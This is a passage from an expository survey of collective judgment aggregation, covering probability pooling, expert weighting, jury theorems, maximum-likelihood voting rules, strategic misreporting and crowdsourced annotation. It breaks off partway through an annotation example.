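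Averaging works less well for an outsider with no opinion who consults two experts. Suppose the outsider would adopt either expert's probability after hearing only that expert, and the average after hearing both. Several philosophers and statisticians have shown that this is coherent only if the outsider is certain that the experts will agree. Suppose the first expert gives the highest probability that either might give, say 0.9. The outsider should now believe 0.9, and this must equal the average they expect to adopt after hearing the second expert. They must therefore expect the second expert's answer to be 0.9 on average, and since it can't be higher, it must be exactly 0.9. The same argument then applies to each lower probability in turn, which rules out any disagreement.

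Averaging has a clear advantage for decisions when the members want the same things. If they all expect one charity to do more good than another, the average of their probabilities gives the same ranking, and Elkin and Pettigrew show that no other rule for single probabilities guarantees this. The guarantee fails when the members' goals differ. In one of their examples, Jasper and Kamal are deciding whether to see *Ocean*, which is either a nature documentary or a heist film. Jasper gives a documentary a probability of 3/4, and would gain 3 units of enjoyment from it but lose 5 from a heist film. Kamal has the opposite probabilities and tastes. Each expects to gain 1 unit, so both want to go. But their average probability is 1/2 for each type of film, which would lead both to expect a loss of 1 unit, so the group should stay at home. No pooling function avoids every case like this.

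### Keeping the disagreement

A group can also report a set of probabilities instead of one. Elkin and Pettigrew consider two versions. The epidemiologists could report only their three figures (0.2, 0.6 and 0.7), or every weighted average of them, which is the range from 0.2 to 0.7.

Both versions avoid some of the problems with averaging. If there is an outbreak, Alice and Bob's probabilities that it is mild run from 0.2 to 0.8, whether they pool before or after the news. The first version also preserves independence, because the group's set contains only the members' own distributions. The second doesn't, because its set includes the equal average that gave "A and B" a probability of 0.41.

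A set of probabilities gives less guidance about what to do than a single probability. Suppose a bet pays €1 if polio is gone by 2030. On a cautious approach, the epidemiologists would buy it for up to 20 cents and sell it for 70 cents or more, but refuse to trade at prices in between. When choosing among several options, a group might reject only those that are worse than some other option on every probability in the set, or choose the option with the best worst case.

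Elkin and Pettigrew find that the first version meets every condition on their main list, but they also describe a serious weakness. If 99 experts say 0.6 and one says 0.01, perhaps to influence the result, the range runs from 0.01 to 0.6. The group can't give the outlier less weight without excluding that expert. Sets also don't combine private evidence. The set for the two jurors who rose from 0.5 to 0.7 contains only 0.7.

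Members may also be unsure of their own probabilities and submit sets of them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies a condition under which every combination of the members' possible beliefs must contribute to some group belief. Suppose one member's probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8 and another's anything from 0.2 to 0.9. Under this condition, the group needs at least one probability between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0.8 and 0.9, so it can't settle on a single probability.

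### Weighting experts by their record

Groups that do want a single distribution often average their members' distributions, and try to choose the weights well. Roger Cooke published a method in 1991 that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used it with 22 experts in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. As a test, the experts also estimated quantities from their own field whose true values the researchers could check.

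For each quantity, an expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert with good judgment answers 20 test questions, about one true answer should fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest value. Each expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for how well the expert's results fit this pattern and one for how narrow the expert's ranges are. Experts whose results fit the pattern too poorly get no weight.

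The combined estimate for a world 5°C warmer was that ice sheets would add a median of 51 cm to sea levels by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

Nobody can check that forecast yet, but researchers can test the weights on questions with known answers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, repeatedly setting the weights on 80% of a study's test questions and scoring the combined forecasts on the other 20%. Performance-based weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines statistical accuracy (how well the answers fit the forecast probabilities) with precision (how narrow the forecast ranges are). The advantage came from precision, as equal weights were more statistically accurate but gave much wider ranges.

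## When is the collective result likely to be true?

*Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) analyzes 787 usable entries from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The median guess was 1,207 lb and the true weight was 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%. Most individual guesses were much less accurate. A quarter were below 1,162 lb, and another quarter were above 1,236 lb.

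Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found small mistakes in these figures. According to Galton's working papers, the median guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb, which was also the average guess. More people guessed too high than too low, but the low guesses were further from the truth, so the errors cancelled out.

Galton thought the average competitor was about as well qualified to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most competitors were probably butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. One contest can't show how often crowds are this accurate, or what kind of crowd is needed. Jury theorems work out mathematically which assumptions about the agents make larger groups more reliable.

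### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem of 1785 covers majority votes on a yes/no question with a correct answer. It assumes competence, meaning every voter has the same probability of being right and this probability is above one half. It also assumes independence, meaning that learning whether some voters are right does not change the probability that the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

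Suppose each voter is independently right 60% of the time. With three voters, the probability that all of them are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near 60%, so it becomes very unlikely to fall below half. By the same reasoning, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

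A secret ballot doesn't guarantee that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence one another may still share evidence, ways of thinking or a hot and noisy room. Anything that misleads one of them is then likely to mislead others.

In one simple model of dependence, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when judging alone, and the copying probability is 1/4. When the leader is wrong, each other voter is right with probability 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, so the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong too. The majority of a million voters is therefore right only 60% of the time, the same as the leader alone. If the copying probability were 1/10, each other voter would still be right 54%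 of the time when the leader was wrong, and the majority of a large group would almost always be right. The threshold is a copying probability of 1/6, at which each other voter is right half the time when the leader is wrong.

### From yes/no questions to numbers

When there are more than two options, a group can choose correctly even if each voter is usually wrong. If each voter picks the correct one of three options with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 30%, the correct option will almost certainly win a plurality in a large enough group. Christian List and Robert Goodin published a general version of this result in 2001.

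Dietrich and List (2026) prove a similar theorem for medians on any number of issues. Their Theorem 4 assumes that agents are independent, equally prone to each kind of error, and competent on every issue. An agent is competent on an issue if, whatever the true value is, the probability of not guessing too low and the probability of not guessing too high are each above one half. Under these assumptions, the probability that the median is exactly right increases as the group grows and approaches 1.

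Competent agents may rarely be exactly right. Suppose each guess, in whole pounds, has a 49% chance of being too low, a 49% chance of being too high and a 2% chance of being correct. Each agent then avoids each of these errors 51% of the time. The median of 787 such guesses is exactly right just over 40% of the time, and the median of 10,001 is right about 95% of the time.

The theorem depends on that 2% because the two probabilities in the definition of competence always add up to 1 plus the probability of an exact answer. If nobody ever gives an exact answer, they can't both exceed one half. When the quantity is continuous, the group normally has to round the values before the theorem applies.

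Galton's competitors don't seem to have been competent in this sense. According to Wallis, only one person guessed the exact weight, and that guess was 353rd from the bottom. The 434 guesses above it, 55% of the total, were too high. If each competitor's chance of guessing too high had been at most 50%, the chance of at least 434 doing so would have been less than 1%. A larger crowd with the same tendencies would probably have produced a collective estimate near 1,208 lb instead of the true weight of 1,197 lb.

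When its assumptions hold, Theorem 4 also implies that a large group is unlikely to contradict itself. The true answers to connected issues are always consistent, so a group that is right about all of them must be consistent too. Suppose 101 experts judge the three climate statements, and each is right 60% of the time on each statement. Each majority is wrong about 2% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most about 6%, and the panel is consistent at least about 94% of the time. With only three experts, each majority is wrong about 35% of the time, so this argument doesn't guarantee any level of consistency.

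However, a larger group can be more likely to reach an inconsistent result. Suppose a large population of experts is split equally among the positions of the three original climate experts, whose majority views contradicted one another. The more experts we draw from this population, the more likely their majority views are to contradict one another in the same way.

### When the evidence misleads everyone

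Dietrich and List call the assumptions of Theorem 4 "very unrealistic". The easiest assumption to relax is that all agents are equally accurate. If agents are independent and competent on average, the median of a very large group is still almost certain to be right. But adding members can make a group less accurate if the new ones are worse. For example, the best annotator was 95% accurate alone, but the group was 82% accurate once two weaker annotators were added.

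Independence and competence are harder to justify together than separately. Suppose a jury hears a convincing witness who is lying. Given this testimony, the jurors' errors may well be independent, but most jurors are likely to be wrong. Across all trials, with honest and dishonest witnesses, each juror may usually be right, but the errors are not independent, because a lie that fools one juror will probably fool others.

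Theorem 5 addresses this by letting the agents' accuracy depend on the situation, which includes shared evidence and any other common influence. Agents must be independent once the situation is fixed, but they only need a tendency to be competent. On a yes/no question, they have this tendency if an accuracy of ½ + ε is at least as probable as an accuracy of ½ − ε, for every ε above 0. For example, voters must be 60% accurate at least as often as they are 40% accurate. Under these conditions, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability approaches a limit below 1 unless the agents are competent in every situation.

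Suppose voters are right 60% of the time in four situations out of five, and 40% of the time in the fifth. A single voter is right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. The majority of a very large group is almost always right in the first four situations and almost always wrong in the fifth, so it is right about 80% of the time. The table compares these voters with voters who are right 56% of the time in every situation.

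| Number of voters | Majority right, if accuracy is always 56% | Majority right, if accuracy is 60% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 59% | 59% |
| 11 | 66% | 65% |
| 101 | 89% | 79% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The dependence between these voters is very weak. Learning that one of them is right raises the probability that another is right from 56% to only 57%. This dependence barely affects a committee of 11, but with it, going from 101 voters to a million raises the majority's chance of being right by little more than one percentage point.

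Without a tendency to competence, larger groups can be less accurate. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and each voter is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones. Overall, a single voter is right 65% of the time, a majority of three voters 66%, a majority of 11 voters 62%, and a majority of a very large group only 50%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article suggests that a group might approach certainty only if each new member brings new evidence. For example, many doctors could each test the same patient for a virus. But if all the test kits have the same fault, more tests will not correct it.

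### Correcting a known bias

A group can allow for its agents' bias if the bias is predictable. *A skewed jury theorem* (Kilinc 2025) replaces the median with other quantiles, such as the value a quarter of the way up the list. Dietrich and List explain that if the group chooses a quantile that offsets the bias, each agent's probabilities of not guessing too low and not guessing too high need only add up to more than 1. The two probabilities don't both have to exceed one half.

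Suppose radiologists report a tumour on only 40% of the scans that contain one, and on 10% of the scans that don't. In a large group, the share who report a tumour will be close to 40% or 10%, so a majority vote will almost never find one. If the group instead reports a tumour whenever more than 25% of its members do, even if they are a minority, 101 independent radiologists will be right more than 99% of the time, whether or not there is a tumour.

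The group also has to know the bias. If the radiologists reported tumours on 30% of clear scans, a large group using the same threshold would raise a false alarm on almost every clear scan. The guess that matched the weight of Galton's ox was about 45% of the way up the list, but the organisers could have known to choose that position only from earlier competitions with the same bias.

### Voting rules as estimates

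We can also derive a rule from a model of how agents make mistakes. Such a model, called a noise model, gives the probability of every possible input for each possible truth. A maximum-likelihood rule returns the possible truth that makes the agents' actual inputs most probable. If all possible truths were equally probable before anyone submitted anything, this is also the most probable truth given those inputs.

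Suppose an annotator who is right 95% of the time answers "yes", and two who are right 60% of the time answer "no". If "yes" is correct, the probability of these answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If "no" is correct, it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The rule returns "yes" because that makes the observed answers more probable. For independent voters, this is a weighted vote in which a voter with accuracy p has weight log(p/(1 − p)). The best annotator therefore counts about as much as seven annotators who are right 60% of the time. In practice, the group must first estimate each annotator's accuracy.

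For numbers, the maximum-likelihood rule is the average if errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the median if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. Wallis found that Galton's data had a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution, but the guesses were also lopsided, and the average did better than the median.

### From Condorcet's noise model to the Kemeny rule

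Condorcet also proposed a noise model for rankings. Each voter orders each pair of candidates correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half, and all these judgments are independent. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, shows why this leads to the Kemeny rule. If there are M pairs of candidates and a voter's ranking disagrees with the true one on d of them, the probability of that voter's ranking is:

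p^(M − d) × (1 − p)^d

For n voters with D disagreements in total, we multiply their probabilities:

p^(nM) × ((1 − p)/p)^D

The first factor is the same for every possible true ranking. Since p is above one half, (1 − p)/p is below 1, so the likelihood is highest for the ranking with the fewest disagreements, which is the Kemeny ranking whatever the exact value of p. Condorcet solved the cases of two and three candidates, and the economist Peyton Young extended the solution to any number about two centuries later.

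In an example of Young's, 60 voters rank three candidates:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| Alice–Bob–Carol | 23 |
| Bob–Carol–Alice | 17 |
| Carol–Alice–Bob | 10 |
| Carol–Bob–Alice | 8 |
| Bob–Alice–Carol | 2 |

The majorities form a cycle. Bob–Carol–Alice has 76 disagreements with the votes, and the next best ranking, Alice–Bob–Carol, has 80. If p is 0.6, each extra disagreement divides the likelihood by 1.5, so Bob–Carol–Alice is about five times (1.5⁴) as likely as Alice–Bob–Carol.

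Oddly, the model allows a voter to submit a cycle, which would happen 24% of the time with three candidates and p = 0.6. A later version, the Mallows model, allows only proper rankings and makes each one less probable the more it disagrees with the true ranking. It also leads to the Kemeny rule.

The most likely ranking doesn't always start with the candidate who is most likely to be the best. In an earlier example, three voters submitted Alice–Bob–Carol and two submitted Bob–Carol–Alice. The Kemeny ranking is Alice–Bob–Carol, with four disagreements. The two rankings that put Bob first have five and six, while the other ranking that puts Alice first has nine. The probability that a candidate is the best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put that candidate first. If p is 0.55, this is 44% for Bob and 40% for Alice. If p is 0.7, it is 62% for Alice and 37% for Bob.

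Young (1988) found in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the Borda rule is sometimes better at identifying the best candidate, even though Condorcet's method finds the most likely ranking. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) explains that this happens when the votes are noisy enough.

### Other noise models

Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common voting rules are maximum-likelihood rules for some noise model with independent votes. They found that every scoring rule, which gives candidates points for their position in each voter's ranking, is one. If a voter's probability of putting the best candidate in a position is proportional to 2 to the power of that position's points, the candidate with the most points is the most likely to be the best.

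| Probability that a voter puts the best candidate first, second, last | Rule | Winner in Young's example |
|---|---|---|
| 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | Borda | Bob |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Plurality | Alice |

Under the second model, coming second is no better a sign than coming last. Alice wins under plurality, with 23 first places to Bob's 19. Under the first model, second places matter, and Bob has 31 to Alice's 12.

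Some rules don't fit any such model. If a candidate is the most likely to be the best given one group's votes, and also given another group's, then the same candidate must be the most likely given all the votes, because the likelihoods multiply. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, fails this test:

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 |
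|---|---|---|
| Alice–Bob–Carol | 4 | 0 |
| Alice–Carol–Bob | 0 | 4 |
| Bob–Alice–Carol | 6 | 3 |
| Carol–Alice–Bob | 3 | 6 |

In Group 1, Carol goes out first and Alice beats Bob 7–6. In Group 2, Bob goes out first and Alice beats Carol 7–6. But when the groups vote together, Alice goes out first because she has eight first places and Bob and Carol have nine each. The Copeland and ranked-pairs rules fail the same kind of test. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that, among rules that choose winners, treat candidates alike and meet a technical continuity condition, only scoring rules can pass.

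Fitting some noise model is only a weak point in a voting rule's favor, because the model may be unrealistic. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every voting rule fits some noise model if votes can depend on one another in any way. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) suggests that a rule that fits only a contrived model could perhaps be changed to fit a more plausible one.

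### When there is no fact to find

All these results assume that there is a correct answer and that it doesn't depend on the vote. The calculations can't show whether this is true. Suppose 60 of 101 friends vote for a party on Friday and 41 for Saturday. If we assume that each is right 60% of the time, Friday is 1.5¹⁹, or about 2,200, times as likely as Saturday to be the correct day. But if they are only saying which day suits them, there is no correct day and the figure is meaningless. They may still have good reason to follow the majority, because majority rule treats them equally.

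People disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article argues that jury theorems could apply even if humans created moral standards, provided that society settled on them before the vote. According to the article, unclear questions are a bigger problem in politics. If some people vote for the presidential candidate who would do most for the public good, and others for the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, there is no single standard for judging whether the majority was right.

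Votes that express preferences can still be evidence about what a larger population wants. If 60% of a city's residents want a playground, a majority of 101 randomly chosen residents will also want it about 98% of the time. The city council could then conclude with some confidence that most residents want the playground, but not that it would be safe or affordable.

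## Can agents gain by misreporting?

Suppose three agents estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 30. If the group takes the average, 20, the third agent can move the result to its own estimate of 30 by reporting 60. If the group takes the median, also 20, the third agent can't gain by misreporting, because any report of 20 or more leaves the median at 20 and any lower report reduces it.

Jury theorems and noise models assume that agents report what they think. Under averaging, one agent's exaggeration gives the others a reason to exaggerate too. If reports can range from 0 to 100, the first two agents will report 0 to pull the average down, and the third will report 90 to bring it back to 30. These reports form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can get a better result by changing only their own report. If the highest permitted report were 60, the third agent would choose that, and the average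 would be 20. The result then depends on the limits of the scale, which are unrelated to what the agents believe.

### What counts as manipulation

Dietrich and List say that an agent can manipulate the result on an issue if the result differs from the agent's sincere judgment and the agent can move it in the direction of that judgment by misreporting while everyone else's inputs stay the same. The false report may concern a different issue. Only the direction of the change matters, so a report of 120 in the opening example is also manipulation, even though it moves the average past 30 to 50, further from 30 than it was before.

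An election has one winner, but a group judgment usually covers several issues, so an agent who misreports may gain on one and lose on another. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) notes that judgment aggregation has no standard definition of manipulation, and compares three. Dietrich and List count a gain on any single issue as manipulation. Endriss and colleagues instead ask whether misreporting makes the group agree with the agent on more propositions overall.

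### Why independence matters

Dietrich and List's Theorem 2 states that if a rule accepts every profile of consistent inputs and gives nobody an opportunity to manipulate, it must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity.

A rule that no one can manipulate must satisfy independence. Suppose a rule violates it, so that an expert on the GDP panel can change the group's GDP estimate without changing their own. One set of figures for productivity and employment leads the group to 2,800 billion euros, and another leads it to 3,000 billion. If the expert's own GDP estimate is above 2,800 billion, an expert who believes the first set can gain by submitting the second. If it is 2,800 billion or less, an expert who believes the second set can gain by submitting the first.

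If a rule violates reinforcement monotonicity, the group result can change when an agent adopts it as their own view. An agent who sincerely holds that view can then restore the result by submitting the earlier report instead. In the opening example, if the third agent switches from 30 to 20, the average falls from 20 to about 16.7. An agent who really believes 20 can bring the average back to 20 by reporting 30.

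The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Plurality on a single issue satisfies both, but an agent can still gain by misreporting. If five agents estimate 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30, and ties go to the lower number, the result is 10, and the agent who estimates 30 can raise it to 20 by reporting 20. To rule this out, the result must also stay the same when an agent's estimate moves closer to it. Dietrich and List's full list also includes the condition that when an agent who agrees with the result changes their estimate, the result moves no further than the estimate does. The median satisfies all these conditions, as does any other fixed position in the order, such as the second-lowest estimate.

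### Connected issues

Theorem 3 follows from Theorem 2 and the earlier impossibility theorem for non-simple problems, such as the GDP panel's. Suppose a rule for such a problem accepted every consistent profile, always returned a consistent result, satisfied anonymity and pairwise neutrality, and could not be manipulated. By Theorem 2, it would also satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity. It would then meet all six conditions that, by the earlier theorem, no rule can meet together, so no such rule exists.

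If the GDP panel uses a premise-based rule and multiplies median productivity by median employment, its GDP estimate is 2,756 billion euros. Expert 2 estimated 3,393 billion and so thinks this is far too low. Expert 2 also gave the lowest estimate of productivity, 87 thousand. By reporting 116 thousand instead, Expert 2 can raise the median from 106 thousand to 116 thousand and the group's GDP estimate to 3,016 billion. However, this moves the group's productivity estimate even further from what Expert 2 believes.

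A group can avoid manipulation if it gives up one of the other conditions. The court that accepts a finding only if every judge accepts it gives up pairwise neutrality, and no judge can manipulate its findings. A judge who rejects a finding already blocks it, and a judge who accepts a finding can do nothing more to get it accepted.

A similar theorem about elections is much older. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that if voters may have any preferences and at least three candidates can win, every rule that always picks one winner is either a dictatorship or open to strategic voting. Suppose a hiring committee of three uses the Borda rule for four candidates. Two members submit Alice–Bob–Carol–Dan, and the third honestly submits Bob–Alice–Carol–Dan. Alice wins with 8 points to Bob's 7. If the third member submits Bob–Carol–Dan–Alice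 instead, Bob wins with 7 points to Alice's 6.

Theorem 3 assumes anonymity and neutrality, which Gibbard and Satterthwaite did not need to derive dictatorship. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List had already derived dictatorship for yes/no judgments that are closely enough connected logically. For rankings, their result covers rules that return a whole ranking rather than only a winner, as in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

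### Probabilities

Switching from judgments to probabilities allows independence without a dictator, but it doesn't prevent manipulation. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) proves this for rules that turn every profile of coherent probabilities over at least three possible outcomes into coherent group probabilities. If the group adopts any distribution that all its members share, and no member is a dictator, a member can sometimes manipulate the group's probability for some event.

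The proof uses results from earlier sections. A rule that nobody can manipulate must satisfy independence. With at least three outcomes, the only rules that satisfy independence and respect consensus are weighted averages. But any agent whose weight is between 0 and 1 can pull a weighted average towards their own view by exaggerating. If Carys reports a probability of 1 that polio will be gone by 2030, instead of the 0.7 she believes, the three epidemiologists' average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The only way to prevent this is to give one agent all the weight. The theorem still holds if the group has to respect a consensus only when everyone is certain about everything.

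For a single yes/no question, the median works, and the epidemiologists could use it. For several questions, Dietrich and List describe a partial solution in which the group takes the median probability for each of a few basic questions, assumes the answers are independent, and calculates all other probabilities from these. Agents then can't manipulate the basic probabilities, but they can still manipulate the others. The independence assumption is also strong, since two of the example questions are whether carbon dioxide emissions will fall by half by 2030 and whether warming will exceed 1.5°C by 2050, and few climate experts would treat those as independent.

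### Outcomes and reasons

An agent who can change the group view by misreporting gains from doing so only if they prefer the result. Dietrich and List (2007) give the example of a university committee that grants tenure if and only if a candidate is good at both teaching and research. The committee votes on these two premises and derives its decision from the results.

| | Good at teaching | Good at research | Deserves tenure |
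|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Result if all are sincere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result if Member 3 votes "no" on research | Yes | No | No |

Member 3 gains from a false vote on research if they care only about the decision, but loses if they care about the reasons, for example because the reasons will set a precedent. Member 3 believes the candidate is good at research, and the false vote makes the committee deny this while leaving its view on teaching unchanged. A simple majority decides each premise, so a sincere vote on a premise can never make the result on that premise worse for the voter.

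Member 2 can block tenure in the same way, by voting "no" on teaching. A member who opposes tenure and cares about nothing else never does worse by voting "no" on both premises than by voting sincerely. If Members 2 and 3 both do this, the committee refuses tenure, as it would in a direct vote on the decision. Dietrich and List proved that when everyone cares only about the conclusion and votes in this way, the two procedures always reach the same conclusion. But under the premise-based procedure, the committee now also records that the candidate is bad at both teaching and research, although most members think the candidate is good at each.

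Nobody can manipulate a direct vote on tenure, but such a vote can waste information. De Clippel and Eliaz's *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* shows that when strategic members all want the right decision and have imperfect evidence about the premises, voting on the premises uses their evidence more efficiently, whatever the size of the group. So the case against premise-based voting depends on members having conflicting aims.

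Even a rule that nobody can manipulate doesn't guarantee honesty, because agents may not want the group to share their beliefs. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who believes carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, but will pay higher taxes if the group says so. The owner has a reason to lie under majority voting, and even as a dictator, whose report alone decides the group's view. Students who grade their competitors' work may have a similar motive.

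### What stands in the way

To manipulate a result, an agent must know enough about the other inputs, work out which false report would help, and be willing to submit it. Dietrich and List find it somewhat reassuring that these conditions often fail.

Under some rules, misreporting is risky for an agent who doesn't know what the others will report. In the Borda example, the third member gained by putting Alice last. Had the other two submitted Alice–Carol–Bob–Dan and Carol–Alice–Bob–Dan, the same report would have made Carol win instead of Alice, which the third member would have liked less. Under averaging, an agent only needs to know whether the result is likely to be too high or too low. The members who oppose tenure need no information, since voting "no" on both premises can't make tenure more likely.

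Computing a useful lie can also be hard. Endriss and colleagues proved that manipulating a premise-based rule is NP-complete when agents judge complex logical formulas and want to agree with the group on as many propositions as possible, even though the rule's result is easy to compute. In their proof, the last of three agents can gain only if some assignment of true and false makes a given formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is itself NP-complete. As with the Kemeny rule, this result concerns the worst cases, and manipulation can still be easy in simple ones like the tenure committee, where members can see at once what to do.

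Members' willingness to misreport may matter more than their ability to do so. Members who discuss an issue before they vote risk their reputations if they then vote against what they said, and some people value voting honestly for its own sake.

### How often do people misreport?

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested this with 120 people, mostly students, in groups of five. Each group divided 100 units of money among three projects. The experimenters assigned each participant an ideal division and paid them more the closer the group's result came to it. Half the groups used the average of their members' proposals, and the other half used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added to 100.

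Only 6% of the 1,440 proposals under averaging were sincere, compared with 19% of the 1,440 under the scaled median. People learned to exaggerate under averaging even when they didn't know one another's ideals. The share of sincere proposals fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding one role in which a sincere proposal was the expected strategy.

The low figure for the median is surprising, because sincerity was part of the expected equilibrium in 18 of the 20 roles. But many participants couldn't improve the result whatever they proposed, so they lost nothing by misreporting. Some also said they had tried to irritate the others. About 60% of proposals were as good as any other for the person who made them, assuming everyone else was sincere.

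In the remaining two roles, a participant could gain by misreporting, but a profitable misreport was hard to find. In one of these roles, the participant's ideal was 20, 20 and 60. If everyone reported sincerely, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By proposing 35, 35 and 30, the participant could have changed the medians to 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to 20, 20 and 60. Nobody in either role found such a proposal. Average payoffs were about 18% higher under the scaled median than under averaging.

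These figures probably overstate how often people would lie about their real opinions, because the participants were pursuing goals they had just been assigned. In *Why Do Committees Work?*, participants received private evidence about a fact, sent one another yes/no messages and then voted. Their messages were truthful, and their decisions were better than standard theory predicts, even when the theory allows for a dislike of lying. But in *Truth by Consensus* (Camera, Garratt and Monnet, 2024), participants routinely misreported an event they had all seen when they could profit by doing so.

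Many judging panels drop the highest and lowest scores and average the rest to limit exaggeration. This reduces the gain from exaggerating but doesn't remove it. Suppose five judges give 80, 82, 86, 88 and 90, and a sixth thinks the performance deserves 84 but reports 100 to raise the result. A plain average would rise from 85 to 87.7. With trimming, the panel drops the 100 but keeps the 90 it would otherwise have dropped, so the result still rises from 85 to 86.5. In *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) found both in theory and in experiments that voters keep exaggerating unless the trimming is extreme. The most extreme form leaves only the median.

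Evidence from real competitions is more encouraging. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) studies 29,383 scores that judges gave to 5,305 runs in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic sport in which skiers perform tricks. Until the 2018/19 season, a run's result was the average of five judges' scores out of 100. Since then, panels have had six or seven judges and have dropped the highest and lowest scores.

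| | Men's competitions | Women's competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points from a judge of the skier's own country, without trimming | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Extra points from a judge of the skier's own country, with trimming | −0.10 | 0.21 |

Krumer and colleagues found significant favouritism before the change and mostly insignificant favouritism after it, allowing for differences between runs and between judges. The bias was small even before the change, since an extra half point from one of five judges raises the average by only a tenth of a point.

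Reputation may explain why trimming worked better here than in the laboratory. The official results show the dropped scores crossed out, so everyone can see which judge gave them. Since the 2019/20 season, officials have also used an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores. This may also have contributed, although scores for the same run did not become more alike after the alert was introduced.

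## What if each agent supplies only part of the information?

Freeski judges score every run in a competition, but many groups can't ask each member to judge everything. Of the 164 online workers who labelled the 800 sentence pairs, only one labelled them all, and 124 labelled 20 each. Endriss lists inputs this incomplete among the open problems of collective information.

A blank can mean that an agent doesn't know the answer or never saw the question. *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources* (Endriss and Fernández) records the two separately but counts neither as a disagreement when measuring the distance between annotations. Blanks also limit the choice of rules, since a representative-voter rule, which returns one agent's input, would have only one complete annotation to choose from.

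### Ten labels for each item

The sentence-pair labels come from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, in which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether non-experts could replace experts in language research. They used Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do short tasks for small sums. Workers supplied ten labels for each item in five tasks, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82.

| Task | Items | Combined non-expert labels | Comparison |
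|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 | Four workers matched one expert on average | One expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | Correlation of 0.952 with established ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence entails another | 800 | 89.7% matched the expert labels | Experts agreed on 91% and 96% of items in two checks |
| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | 94% matched | No expert figure |
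| Choose the meaning of "president" | 177 | 99.4% matched | 98% for the best software of the time |

The only mismatch in the last task occurred because the experts had mistakenly labelled the president of Egypt as the head of a company. Fear was the only emotion for which even ten workers together did not match an expert.

The entailment result depends on the tie-breaking rule. The workers split 5–5 on 65 of the 800 pairs, and Snow and colleagues broke these ties at random. Endriss and Fernández found that accuracy rises to 91.9% if every tie counts as "no" and falls to 87.5% if every tie counts as "yes". The workers answered "yes" 57% of the time, although "yes" was correct for exactly half of the pairs.

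Snow and colleagues also gave more weight to workers who did well on items with known answers. This raised accuracy on the entailment task by four percentage points on average, but experts have to label some items first.

### Estimating labels and error rates together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already proposed a method that needs no known answers. They designed it for patient records, where the truth may not be available. The method starts with a guess at the labels. It then uses those labels to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses the error rates to work out the most likely labels, and repeats these two steps.

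Suppose three annotators judge seven sentence pairs, and Petra doesn't see the last one:

| Pair | Nina | Omar | Petra | Majority | Probability of "yes" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.89 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.57 |
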